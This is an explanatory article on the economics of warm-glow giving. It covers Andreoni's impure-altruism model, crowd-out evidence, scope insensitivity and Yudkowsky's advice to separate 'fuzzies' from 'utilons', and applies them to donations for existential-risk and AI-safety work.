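# Warm-glow giving and the funding of existential-risk and AI-safety work

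## What Andreoni's model says about why people give

Warm-glow giving is an economic account of charity in which donors gain something from the act of giving itself, apart from what the gift achieves. The American economist James Andreoni (1959–2026) formalized the idea in two papers of 1989 and 1990, and it has become economists' standard way of describing charitable giving. In the tribute *William Nordhaus (1941-2026) and Jim Andreoni (1959-2026)*, fellow economist Roth (2026) called the 1990 paper one of the foundational papers about effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. He added that, from the paper's point of view, much altruism is not primarily of the effective sort.

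That gap matters in practice to anyone who gives money to reduce existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential, including the risk from advanced AI. Such a donor wants the risk to fall and probably also wants to feel good about giving, and these two motives can lead the donor to fund different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 advice to buy the good feeling and the good results separately relies on much the same distinction. Andreoni's model shows how the two motives combine in a single gift, and what each implies for a donor's giving when other people give more or less.

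### Pure altruism and its trouble with the facts

Economists usually treat charity as a privately funded public good. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A lower risk of extinction is one of the clearest examples, but famine relief counts too, because a person who wants a hungry child fed gets what she wants no matter who buys the food. According to Andreoni and Scholz (1998), formal models of altruism along these lines begin with Becker's *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974).

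A donor splits her income w between her own consumption x and a gift g, so x + g = w. Everyone else, including the state, gives a total of R, so the charity has G = g + R. A pure altruist has the utility function U(x, G). She cares about her own consumption and how much the charity has, but not about who gave it. She gives up to the point where U_x = U_G, when one more dollar would be worth as much to her given to the charity as spent on herself.

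Adding R to both sides of her budget gives x + G = w + R. Only the sum on the right, her "social income", limits her choice of x and G. If the state taxes her one dollar and passes it to the charity, her income w falls by a dollar and giving by others, R, rises by a dollar, so her social income doesn't change. She still wants the same x and G, so she cuts her gift by exactly one dollar. Economists call this fall in giving crowd-out. Under pure altruism it is complete, meaning the charity ends up with the same amount as before, provided she was already giving at least as much as the tax.

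Andreoni's *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) shows that, under the same assumptions, the share of people who give shrinks to zero as the number of people in the economy grows. Suppose everyone has U = 0.5 ln x + 0.5 ln G. The condition U_x = U_G then becomes x = G, so each giver keeps as much as the charity receives in total. If everyone has an income of 100, nine people give 10 each, for a total of 90, and ninety-nine people give 1 each, for a total of 99. The total never exceeds 100, one person's income, however many people join. If incomes differ, anyone who earns less than the charity's total gives nothing, so in a large population only the richest give.

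Real charity does not fit the pure-altruism model. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) notes that most households give something every year, and that average giving in the United States is nearly 2% of income. Measured crowd-out is also far below the nearly 100% that pure altruism predicts. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) lists the field estimates then available, which were about 28% and about 5% in two lines of work on government spending and charitable gifts, and roughly 13% for public radio.

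Those estimates are open to criticism. The early studies could not match private gifts to government spending on the same service, which pushes the estimates toward zero, and a famine or an epidemic can raise private and public giving together. But Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, reviewed later studies, which compared private and public money organization by organization, and found that these still produced small figures. Measurement error alone does not seem to explain the gap between theory and data.

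### Adding the glow

Andreoni's repair was to put the gift into the utility function a second time: U(x, G, g). The budget is the same as before, x + g = w, with G = g + R. The gift now works through two channels. It raises the total, which the donor values as an altruist, and it gives her a private benefit that nobody else shares, the warm glow. She gives until

U_x = U_G + U_g,

so the cost of the last dollar, in lost consumption, equals its altruistic benefit plus its glow. If U_g is zero she is a pure altruist. If U_G is zero she gives for the glow alone. Anyone in between is an impure altruist.

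Andreoni listed similar earlier models, including one by Howard Margolis from 1982 and one by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler from 1984. His own model doesn't specify where the glow comes from. Andreoni and Scholz mention acclaim and status alongside the plain good feeling, and the same term would cover all of these. In the model, glow depends on g, the size of the gift, and not on what the money buys, so two charities of very different quality can yield the same glow for gifts of the same size.

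A worked example helps explain why crowd-out becomes incomplete. Suppose a donor has an income of 100 and utility U = 0.5 ln x + 0.4 ln G + 0.1 ln g, so that altruism has four times the weight of warm glow. If nobody else gives, G equals g, and she gives half her income, or 50.

The state now taxes her 10 and gives it to the charity. Suppose she reacts like a pure altruist and cuts her gift to 40. She still consumes 50 and the charity still has 50, so U_x and U_G are still 0.010 and 0.008. But because her own gift is smaller, the glow from one more dollar has risen from 0.1/50 = 0.0020 to 0.1/40 = 0.0025. Giving another dollar would now add 0.0105 to her utility, more than the 0.010 she would get from spending it on herself, so she raises her gift to about 41.2. The tax of 10 has lowered her gift by 8.8, which is crowd-out of 88%.

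For any income w and giving by others R, the first-order condition of this example reduces to a quadratic, g² + (0.6R − 0.5w)g − 0.1wR = 0. The table gives its solutions for the same tax of 10 at three starting points. The last column shows the part of the pre-tax marginal benefit of giving, U_G + U_g, that comes from glow.

| Already given by others | Gift before tax | Gift after tax | Crowd-out | Glow's share at the margin |
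|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 88% | 20% |
| 100 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 43% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 94% |

The donor has the same preferences in every row, but as her circumstances change, she goes from looking like a near-perfect altruist to looking like someone who barely cares how much the charity receives. However much others gave, crowd-out in this example would not fall below about 17%, because the tax leaves her poorer and that alone makes her give slightly less.

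The model also removes the large-economy problem. Ninety-nine people with these preferences give about 17 each, compared with 1 each for pure altruists. The model also changes the effects of policy. In the pure model, moving income from one giver to another leaves the total unchanged, and subsidies to giving have no effect. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) showed that when givers also feel a warm glow, moving income from less altruistic to more altruistic people raises the total.

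### Why glow matters more as others give more

Diminishing returns explain the pattern in the table. When the charity already has a great deal of money, one more dollar adds little to the altruistic part of the donor's utility, so U_G approaches zero. Her warm glow depends on her own gift, so it does not shrink as the charity's funding grows. At some point, warm glow becomes nearly her only reason to give another dollar.

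Ribar and Wilhelm worked out how general this is. Adding donors has two opposing effects on crowd-out. Each additional impure altruist offsets part of whatever increase the others have left, and with enough donors this alone would cancel a government grant entirely. But more donors also means a larger total, which weakens everyone's altruistic motive at the margin. For a wide class of utility functions, including the ones economists normally use, the second effect is stronger, and crowd-out from a government grant goes to zero in a large economy.

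The result does not hold if the donor treats her own gift and the charity's total as perfect substitutes, as in a utility term of the form ln(G + g). Crowd-out then becomes complete in the limit. The result also requires a warm glow that does not fade as the charity gets richer. That seems true of many donors, though perhaps not of someone who takes pride in supporting a neglected cause.

The shift happens even with few donors. In one illustration, Ribar and Wilhelm give altruism nine times the weight of warm glow (0.09 against 0.01), and crowd-out still falls from 70% with one donor to 37% with 10, 15% with 50 and 9% with 100. Most well-known charities have more than 100 donors.

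They then tested this with data on 125 American international relief and development organizations from 1986 to 1992. The sector suits the question because donors in the United States are unlikely ever to use the services they pay for, which limits the role of self-interest. With controls for year, type of activity, region and changes of leadership at each organization, an extra dollar of government money was associated with a fall of about 13 cents in private gifts. The estimates were consistent with a fall of 23 cents at most. Spending by similar charities mattered even less. The main weakness is that government money is not given out at random, and a growing organization may attract public and private funds at once, which would hide some crowd-out. Donors may also not know how much the government gives, although a rough calculation in the paper suggests that their ignorance would have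 to be very large to make complete crowd-out look like none.

Low crowd-out does not show that donors to famine relief don't care about famine. Crowd-out measures what motivates the next dollar at the current level of funding, and a donor with a nine-to-one preference for altruism would show almost no crowd-out as one of a hundred donors. Ribar and Wilhelm likewise note that these donors may have altruistic concern that has no effect at the margin.

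The argument also holds the need constant while others give more. If others give more because the problem has become worse, the value of another dollar may not have fallen. This is a serious qualification for a risk that grows along with a technology.

### What the experiments found

In field data, donors' preferences are hard to separate from the effects of fundraising, ignorance and other influences on giving. So economists ran laboratory experiments, where they could set both the tax and the amount others gave.

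Andreoni ran an early test in 1993 with 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund, with payoffs listed in a printed table. He designed the payoffs so that players who cared only about their own earnings, and expected the others to do the same, would each put in three tokens, while the group would earn the most if everyone put in six. In the tax condition, each player had to put in at least two tokens, and the table hid this by relabeling two as zero. Self-interested players would still put in three tokens, including the tax. If the tax completely crowded out voluntary giving, the average contribution, including the tax, should have been the same in both conditions.

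Untaxed players contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and taxed players contributed 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax therefore raised total contributions by 0.57 tokens, which means that lower voluntary giving offset 71.5% of it. This crowd-out rose to 84% in the last round with each set of partners, when players had no future rounds together to consider. Two further conditions showed that the layout of the table had not caused the difference between taxed and untaxed players.

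It is less clear that warm glow explains the result. The fund was only money for two strangers in the room, and Andreoni acknowledged that players might have been guarding against exploitation, since a tax guarantees that the others contribute something and so makes generosity safer. He called the behavior broadly consistent with pleasure in giving but claimed no direct evidence on motives. Others had a different kind of evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, for example, found that willingness to pay for public goods correlates with the moral satisfaction of paying.

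In a simpler experiment in 1998, Gary Bolton and Elena Katok had one person divide money with another, who had no say. In one version the decider started with $18 and the recipient with $2; in the other they started with $15 and $5. A pure altruist should choose the same final split in both versions. Crowd-out was 73.7%, close to Andreoni's figure, and Bolton and Katok concluded that their subjects were impure altruists.

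Later results varied widely. In 2005, Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Michael Johnston found either no crowd-out or complete crowd-out, depending on how they described the tax to their subjects. That study and a 2008 one by Heidi Crumpler and Grossman led some readers to see warm glow as the main reason people give.

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) raises two objections to this line of experiments. First, each experiment measured crowd-out at only one level of giving by others, which is not enough to identify the weights on both altruism and warm glow. If an experiment finds 80% crowd-out when others give $10 and the subject has $40, the result is consistent with weights of 0.40 on altruism and 0.10 on warm glow, with weights of 0.09 and 0.70, or with no altruism at all. The second objection is more serious. Andreoni added the warm-glow term because crowd-out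 in the field was incomplete, so finding incomplete crowd-out in the laboratory is a test the model could hardly have failed.

The prediction in the table above that crowd-out should fall as others give more offers a real test of the model, because nobody built it in on purpose. To check it, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues had to control everything a charity received, which is impossible with an ordinary charity that has other donors, so they made a separate charity for each subject. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had just suffered severe fire damage. The local Red Cross would buy the child books with whatever the student gave plus a fixed sum from a foundation, and nobody else was providing books. Each student made six decisions, with $40 or $46 to divide and between $4 and $34 already coming from the foundation. The experimenters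 then carried out one of the six at random.

When the foundation gave little ($4, rising to $10 at the student's expense), crowd-out was 97%, which is not statistically distinguishable from complete crowd-out. When it gave a lot ($28, rising to $34), crowd-out was 82%. The same students would therefore have looked like pure altruists in an experiment with small foundation gifts and impure altruists in one with large gifts, which may explain some of the variation in earlier results. The drop in crowd-out is in the direction the model predicts, though the evidence for it is not overwhelming (p = 0.07). A companion test, in which the foundation gave more without reducing the amount the student had to divide, showed a clearer drop.

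The experiment gave less support to the idea that glow is the main motive. Fitting a utility function of the same form as in the worked example to all the students at once gave a weight of 0.594 on altruism and 0.021 on glow. Fitting it to each student separately classified 44% as pure altruists and 39% as impure ones, most of whom put more weight on altruism than on glow. Only 9% gave for glow alone, though they gave slightly more on average than the pure altruists ($21.54 against $20.43).

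Warm glow explains around 5% of giving when everyone is treated as the same average person. It explains roughly a quarter when the individual estimates are added up, because a few students with a very strong warm glow raise the figure. Under both methods, its share rises as the foundation gives more.

These numbers probably overstate how much altruism motivates donors in general. Each student was the only person able to add to one child's books, which is very different from adding a small sum to a cause with thousands of supporters. On this model, the next dollar from a donor to the larger cause should depend mostly on warm glow. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn against applying their estimates for humanitarian aid to other kinds of giving, such as gifts to one's old university. The Pittsburgh weights are also weak evidence of how strongly people care about existential risk. Work on existential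 risk has a humanitarian aim, but donors to it aren't helping a particular child after a house fire.

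## Why good feeling is a poor guide to very large stakes

Each student in Pittsburgh could picture one child and a few books. A donor worried about human extinction has billions of lives to consider, and warm glow will guide her giving well only if it grows with the amount at stake. Much of the evidence on whether it does comes from surveys about the environment.

### The purchase of moral satisfaction

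To value things that nobody sells, such as clean lakes, economists often ask people what they would pay for them. They call this method contingent valuation. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, tried it by telephone on three groups of residents of the Vancouver region. One group valued a long list of environmental services, which ran from wilderness protection to water quality and included preparing for disasters. Another valued only better disaster preparedness. The last group valued only extra rescue equipment and personnel, which are one part of disaster preparedness. People who had started with a broader good then said how much of their figure they would assign to the narrower goods inside it. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, reprints the average answers:

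| Good | Group that began with all services | Group that began with disaster preparedness | Group asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The opening offers of $136, $152 and $123 were close, and the medians did not differ statistically, even though each good was narrower than the last. Respondents valued the same rescue equipment at $14, $75 or $123, depending on what it was bundled with.

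Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people's answers about rescue equipment expressed a willingness to buy a sense of moral satisfaction, not the value of the equipment itself. They equated this satisfaction with warm glow, citing Andreoni. On this view, one good cause is enough to produce the feeling, and adding many more increases it only a little.

The dispute mattered financially because courts could use such surveys to set damages for pollution. Critics working on behalf of Exxon took up the argument after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In 1993, a US government panel advised survey designers to "deflect" the warm glow, but it did not reject the method.

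### From oiled birds to extinction

Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, carried the idea over to existential risk. His main evidence was a study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how large a tax increase they would accept to cover oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the offer by 10%. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a benefit almost the same no matter how many people or animals it helps.

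Yudkowsky's blog post *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) described the birds to readers of Overcoming Bias, and the same figures appear in his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (drafted in 2006, published in 2008). Both works also include cases involving human lives. In one survey, the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, while willingness to pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Willingness to pay therefore rose about 65% for each tenfold increase in risk. If that rate held far beyond the range of the survey, a threat to eight billion people would attract about 32 times as much money as a threat to a thousand, although it would endanger eight million times as many lives.

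The post also describes a program to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees, which people supported far more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Donors who respond to proportions would presumably be unimpressed by a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk, even though, with eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average.

Yudkowsky's chapter presents warm glow as one of three explanations for scope insensitivity. The most widely accepted, it says, is that people picture a single exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. The third is that people have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whatever the question. Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky returns to warm glow in a list of possible reasons why so few people act on existential risks, suggesting that they may buy moral satisfaction more easily by giving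 to other charities. He noted that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk.

Nyborg (2008), in *I Don't Want to Hear About it*, gives an example in which healthy people can pay for cleaner air that helps only people with asthma. A healthy donor who cares only about the glow from the size of her gift will give the same amount regardless of how many people have asthma or how much air each dollar cleans. The same reasoning applies to existential risk. If the same gift brings the same glow whatever the stakes, the glow gives a donor no more reason to help prevent extinction than to help prevent a small harm.

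If a donor gets the same glow from giving $100 to any charity, glow gives her no reason to favor either preventing extinction or preventing a small harm, and even a weak altruistic motive will settle her choice. Glow distorts that choice only if some causes produce more of it per dollar than others. Suppose a gift to an animal shelter is worth 10 to her in glow and 1 in good done, while the same gift to reduce extinction risk is worth 4 in glow and 5 in good done. She picks the shelter because its total value to her is 11, compared with 9 for the other gift. Yudkowsky's remark about other charities depends on the assumption that glow varies in this way. The assumption is plausible, since an oil-soaked bird is easier to picture than a catastrophe that has never happened, but it goes beyond Andreoni's model, in which glow depends only on the size of the gift.

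### Is warm glow the cause?

Bishop, who defends contingent valuation, argues that its critics use Andreoni's term "warm glow" for something else, the pleasure of naming a generous amount in a survey without having to pay it. He calls this the "good feelings hypothesis".

The distinction matters because Andreoni's warm glow would make survey answers insensitive to the size of the benefit only in an extreme case, where a large share of respondents care about the glow and hardly at all about the good itself. Anyone who is even partly altruistic should offer more for a larger benefit. This argument works well for surveys, which ask people to value a whole program. It is weaker for gifts to a large cause, where even a mostly altruistic donor can give the next dollar mainly for the glow, so Bishop's extreme case may be fairly common among actual donors.

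Moral satisfaction from giving an answer that costs nothing does not explain the survey answers well either. Two laboratory studies sold people ordinary private goods for real money, one using restaurant vouchers and the other orange juice, pens and a disposable camera. In both, the value people placed on an item still depended on what it was bundled with, even though buying such goods brings no moral satisfaction. When the goods in one of the studies went to charities instead, the inconsistency disappeared, which is the opposite of what the moral-satisfaction account would suggest. Bishop calls the two studies suggestive rather than definitive.

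He also points out that many surveys find higher offers for larger benefits, citing reviews such as Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). Some of the surveys that don't may have been poorly designed, had small samples, or described a larger program that respondents doubted would work. Sometimes people also don't want more of what is offered. Residents of northern Wisconsin, for example, would pay more to raise the local wolf population to 300 than to 800, because many feared for their pets, livestock and deer.

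*Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) provides more direct evidence against the warm-glow explanation. Yudkowsky's post and chapter both cite its finding that a tenfold change in lives saved made no difference to people's answers, but neither reports what it concluded about the cause. Across 11 experiments, the results were generally inconsistent with the idea that people pay for a warm glow. They also counted against the ideas that people treat the question as a request for a contribution and that they have a limited budget for each kind of good. Baron and Greene favored a simpler explanation, that the type of good stands out in people's minds and its quantity does not. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) similarly observed that people often judge a good's value by how important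 it seems, regardless of how much of it is on offer.

Kahneman also later gave a different account, in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999). It treated dollar answers as expressions of attitude, and attitudes depend far more on the kind of thing in question than on its amount. Yudkowsky's preferred explanation, that people picture a single exhausted bird, comes from the same article.

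Scope insensitivity is real and has been found repeatedly, though not universally, and warm glow is probably not its main cause. Whether a donor's reaction comes from warm glow, a mental picture or a sense of importance, its strength is a poor guide to the number of lives involved. Which explanation is right matters more for choosing a remedy. Buying the good feeling separately, as Yudkowsky later advised, helps a donor whose feelings draw her money to the wrong place, but not one who hasn't registered the quantities and needs to compare the numbers.

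### Glow that depends on results

A donor rarely sees what her gift achieves, so taking her glow from its results may not avoid the problem. *A theory of good intentions* (Niehaus 2020) models a donor whose glow comes from the results she believes her gift achieves. She may get some information before and after giving, and she then believes the most flattering story consistent with that information.

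Such a donor never wants feedback after the gift. If she has sponsored a child overseas and hears nothing, she can assume that he is doing well at school, and news can only spoil that belief. Before the gift, she wants information only if it helps her predict feedback she will get anyway. If a charity is going to publish a trial of its program, she would like to see the results before she gives, to avoid disappointment.

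When Niehaus's donor expects no feedback, she gives to the cause with the highest plausible return, even if another has a higher expected return. Suppose one program has a 1% chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saves nobody, while another is certain to save 10. The first saves one life in expectation and the second saves 10, but she chooses the first and believes that she has saved 100.

Niehaus does not discuss existential risk, so applying the model there is an inference, but it fits closely because few gifts produce less feedback. If no catastrophe happens, a donor cannot easily tell whether her money helped or whether there would have been no catastrophe anyway. Yudkowsky's chapter quotes the essayist Nassim Taleb on this difficulty, which applies to prevention in general. The model then predicts a donor who is very sensitive to the stakes and indifferent to the odds, so long as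 they are above zero. She would favor whichever organization tells the most ambitious story that nobody can refute. This is the reverse of the error in the bird study, and a donor proud of thinking on a large scale may be more prone to it.

Charities have little reason to correct a donor who misjudges her impact. Niehaus shows that if donors want to believe they are making a difference, a charity raises the most by publishing nothing about its effectiveness. Accurate results from an outside evaluator move money to better causes but also disappoint donors, who then give less in total.

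The assumption that people believe the best story available is strong, and Niehaus's background evidence has other explanations. For example, only 3% of American donors say they have done any research comparing charities, but checking may not be worth the trouble for a small gift.

Nyborg reaches a different conclusion about donors with a "consequentialist warm glow," who feel better the more their gifts help others. Such a donor will pay for information about a cause she currently thinks is not worth supporting, because she might discover a new chance to be important to someone. If the news is bad, she still gives nothing and has lost only the price of the information. Under uncertainty, she goes by the expected value, so good news can improve on it, while Niehaus's donor already assumes the best.

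Nyborg contrasts her with a duty-oriented donor, who compares her gift g with the gift g* that she thinks she ought to make. Her self-image is −a(g − g*)², where a is positive, so it worsens the further she falls short. g* is higher for more valuable causes, but if she believes a cause has little value, g* is zero and she has nothing to feel bad about. Learning more could then only create an obligation, so she would pay to avoid finding out. If someone informs her anyway, she may give more and feel worse.

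Some people behave like this in experiments. Jason Dana and colleagues let subjects choose either 5 each for themselves and a stranger or 6 for themselves and 1 for the stranger. Most chose the equal split. When the stranger's payoff was uncertain and subjects could reveal it for free by pressing a button, only about half did, and choices became more selfish.

Again by inference, a duty-oriented person who has heard only vaguely of existential risk has a motive not to look into it, since a large stake could imply a large obligation. The consequentialist donor does have a motive to look into it. In Nyborg's model, however, she becomes happier as more people develop asthma, because her gifts then matter more, a result that Nyborg admits may seem absurd. A donor to existential-risk work with the same motive would likewise be happier believing that the danger is great.

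### Donors who set out to be effective

People can recognise which donation would save more lives, yet only partly follow that judgement when choosing where to give. In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) gave American volunteers hypothetical choices between a more and a less effective way to donate. One choice, with both options shown side by side, was between helping a single identified victim and helping several unidentified ones. Participants who had received no extra guidance answered on a scale where 7 meant definitely the larger group. They averaged 6.1 when asked which option would save more lives, but only 4.5 when asked where they would give.

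The researchers then gave similar tasks to 181 people who identified as effective altruists. This group strongly favored the more effective option in all six paired choices. Participants were also asked to assign an imaginary $1,000 to any charity in the world. Among those given no guidance, 34 of 40 effective altruists picked a charity that experts rated as highly effective, compared with none of 26 members of the public. The study's design partly explains this gap, because the experts also belonged to the effective altruism movement and participants weren't giving away real money. The results still show that a preference for emotionally appealing causes is not fixed. The study does not show whether these donors ignored the warm glow or had learned to get it from giving effectively.

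The task most relevant to existential risk compared a charity that was certain to save some lives with one that would save more in expectation but might save none. Even the effective altruists favored the second charity less when deciding where to give than when judging effectiveness. They averaged 6.5 and 6.9 in the two versions of the question about effectiveness, but 5.7 and 6.3 in the two versions about their own giving. This was the only one of the six tasks with a statistically significant gap between the two. Caviola and colleagues limited the study to causes whose effectiveness is fairly easy to measure. In existential-risk work, the chance that any one gift matters is much smaller, and donors have no comparable measurements to correct their feelings.

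## Dividing the money between good feeling, status and impact

Donors can keep good feeling from influencing a large gift by getting that feeling from a small one. Yudkowsky proposed this in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. Fuzzies are his informal unit for the warm feeling of having done good, and utilons measure the good actually done, counted impartially. The two can differ because fuzzies depend only on what the donor believes. LessWrong's glossary entry *Fuzzies* notes that people can get them through psychological tricks, however inefficient the deed.

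Yudkowsky's fuzzies are close to Andreoni's warm glow, though he did not cite Andreoni. The main difference in how they count the glow is that Andreoni's model includes it in the donor's utility, while Yudkowsky's utilons exclude it.

### Advice to a new billionaire

Yudkowsky began with an old puzzle in economics about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen instead of working an extra hour and donating the pay. If the lawyer earns $300 an hour and kitchen staff cost $20 an hour, the hour at the office would buy fifteen hours of help. Yudkowsky still approved of the volunteering if it keeps the lawyer motivated, so long as the lawyer also donates some of the money earned at the office.

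He gave the example of a walk on which he noticed a car in a driveway with its trunk open and knocked on the door to tell the owners. He already worked for a nonprofit and doubted that this was the best use of that minute. He defended such deeds by saying that they restored his willpower and that his altruism might fade if he got used to walking past problems. To his surprise, admitting that the deed was partly selfish did not spoil the good feeling.

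He then imagined advising a new billionaire. For fuzzies, the billionaire should personally hand a $10,000 check to a hard-working, poor woman who is about to drop out of college. For status, he should give $100,000 to the most fashionable prize of the moment, attend its press events and brag about it for five years. The rest should go wherever it buys the most expected utilons per dollar, with no regard for feeling or status.

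Yudkowsky added that spending on utilons should be at least 20 times spending on fuzzies, because 5% seemed a reasonable overhead for staying altruistic. At that ratio, the $10,000 check calls for at least $200,000 for impact. He left the $100,000 for status out of both figures because he saw it as a substitute for buying a speedboat, not as altruism.

A donor with $2,100 could spend $2,000 on impact and up to $100 on good feeling. Yudkowsky suggested that people who aren't rich get the good feeling from volunteering or holding doors open, and their status from nice clothes.

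He did not explain how he got the number 20, but we can easily work out what would justify it. Suppose the $100 makes our donor more likely to give another $2,000 next year. If it raises that chance by five percentage points, it pays for itself in impact, since 5% of $2,000 is $100. If she would have given the $2,000 anyway, the $100 buys only a good feeling.

The percentage should probably fall as the budget grows, so 5% makes more sense as a ceiling than as a target. Under the rule, a billionaire who gives $100 million for impact could spend $5 million on fuzzies, or 500 checks of $10,000. One commenter on the post doubted that even the fifth large check would feel as good as the first.

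*EAs should donate 2% to warm fuzzy causes and 8% to EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a much larger allowance for good feeling. Someone who earns $80,000 would give $6,400 to effective charities and $1,600 to, say, the local food bank, a ratio of 4 to 1. At that ratio, the donor with $2,100 would move another $320 from impact to feeling. The post's argument is largely about reputation. Americans already give about 2% of their income on average, so a movement that asks for 8% on top of that looks less like a rival to other charities.

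Yudkowsky's post names no existential-risk charity. LessWrong had temporarily banned discussion of the subject at the time, so commenters used "nameless org" to refer to the Singularity Institute, the AI-risk nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter was already dividing time and money as Yudkowsky recommended. This person volunteered two hours a week with children who had learning difficulties, gave cash to the Gates Foundation, and planned to send the Singularity Institute part of the charity donations from an upcoming wedding.

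### When two gifts beat one

Yudkowsky claimed that a donor who tries to buy good feeling, status and impact with the same gift will do badly on all three. In his example, a $10 million check to a breast-cancer charity produces less euphoria than turning one person's life around face to face, and does far less good than the same money could do elsewhere. His claim is plausible, but it depends on which charities exist.

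Suppose a warm charity yields 10 fuzzies and 1 utilon per dollar, and an impact charity yields 0.1 fuzzies and 10 utilons. A donor with $100 can split it between them or give it all to a compromise charity that is fairly good at both. The table shows a weak compromise, with 4 fuzzies and 4 utilons per dollar, and a strong one, with 6 of each.

| Use of $100 | Fuzzies | Utilons |
|---|---|---|
| $45 to the warm charity, $55 to the impact charity | 456 | 595 |
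| All to the weak compromise | 400 | 400 |
| All to the strong compromise | 600 | 600 |

The split beats the weak compromise on both counts and loses to the strong one on both. There is a rough test for cases like this. Take the compromise's fuzzies per dollar as a percentage of the warm charity's, and its utilons per dollar as a percentage of the impact charity's. If the two add up to less than 100%, some split will beat it. The weak compromise scores 40% plus 40%, and the strong one 60% plus 60%. (The exact break-even point here is about 5.3 of each, because the warm charity also does a little good and the impact charity also gives a little glow.)

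If charities differ enormously in impact, it is hard to find one that combines warmth and impact well enough to beat splitting the money between the warmest charity and the most effective one. According to the World Happiness Report (2025), $1,000 given to the best charities may do as much good as $200,000 given to a randomly selected one. If so, a charity with half the warmth of the warmest would need to do about half as much good per dollar as the best to match an even split, or roughly 100 times as much as a typical charity. One that did only ten times as much as a typical charity would be worse than the split. The report compares charities by their effect on happiness, and nobody has comparable figures for existential-risk work. But if the differences there are anywhere near as large, separate gifts are likely to be better there too.

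Some donors think they have found a charity that provides both impact and good feeling. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that Kiva, which lets people make small loans to borrowers in poor countries, had given him the most utilons for his money and the most fuzzies he had ever felt. Yudkowsky asked whether he could have had even more fuzzies by giving less money to one person directly and following what happened to them. Another commenter also liked Kiva, but distrusted his own conclusion that one plan could be so good in several ways at once. His distrust seems reasonable, since a warm feeling about a charity makes it easier to overrate its impact.

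The table also assumes that the tenth dollar brings as much glow as the first. Suppose instead that fuzzies grow with the square root of a gift, so a gift four times as large feels only twice as good, and that $100 to any one charity still yields the same as before. Giving $40 to the warm charity and $60 to the impact charity then produces about 640 fuzzies and 640 utilons, which beats even the strong compromise. The faster the glow from each extra dollar falls, the less it costs to buy fuzzies and utilons separately.

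*Giving more won't make you happier* (2018) describes a donor who felt about as satisfied with gifts of $500 as with gifts of $50,000, even after repeated reminders that the larger ones did 100 times as much. Someone like that can put nearly all the money toward impact with almost no loss of good feeling. But some of the best feelings may require a gift large enough to change a life, such as by keeping someone in college, which $100 won't do. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people who aren't rich can't buy fuzzies as efficiently.

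Andreoni's model doesn't imply any of this, because it has only one charity. The advice to buy good feeling, status and impact separately assumes that some gifts bring much more warm glow per dollar than others, as does Yudkowsky's earlier remark about moral satisfaction.

### What donors do with a choice of two

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) tested how people divide money between a charity they love and one that experts rate as far more effective. They recruited 895 Americans online for the main experiment. Each participant named a favorite charity and then read about a deworming program that experts rated about 100 times more effective than a typical charity. Participants could give away up to $100 and keep the rest, and the researchers carried out the decision of one participant chosen at random.

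When participants had to choose one charity, 18% chose the deworming program. When they could also split the gift 50/50, 52% did so, and average donations to the deworming program rose by 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51. Total giving didn't differ between the groups, so the extra money for deworming was money people would otherwise have given to their favorite charities.

The new option also drew people away from giving everything to deworming, and the share who did so fell from 18% to 3%. A 50/50 split greatly increases the impact of a donor who would have given everything to a favorite charity, but it halves the impact of one who would have given everything to the most effective charity. Yudkowsky's rule reduces the second donor's impact by only about 5%. When participants chose their own proportions, the median choice was 75% for the favorite and 25% for deworming, far from 20 to 1 in favor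 of impact.

Two smaller experiments suggest why splitting appeals to people. In one, 242 participants chose between giving everything to their favorite and various splits. Raising the favorite's share of the split from 10% to 40% increased acceptance by 15 percentage points, but raising it from 60% to 90% added only 5. In the other, people who had chosen a 50/50 split rated how far each option supported a cause they personally cared about. On average, they placed the split about two-thirds of the way from giving everything to deworming to giving everything to their favorite. Half the money had produced more than half the feeling, as it would if each extra dollar adds less warm glow. However, people rating a choice they have just made may want to justify it.

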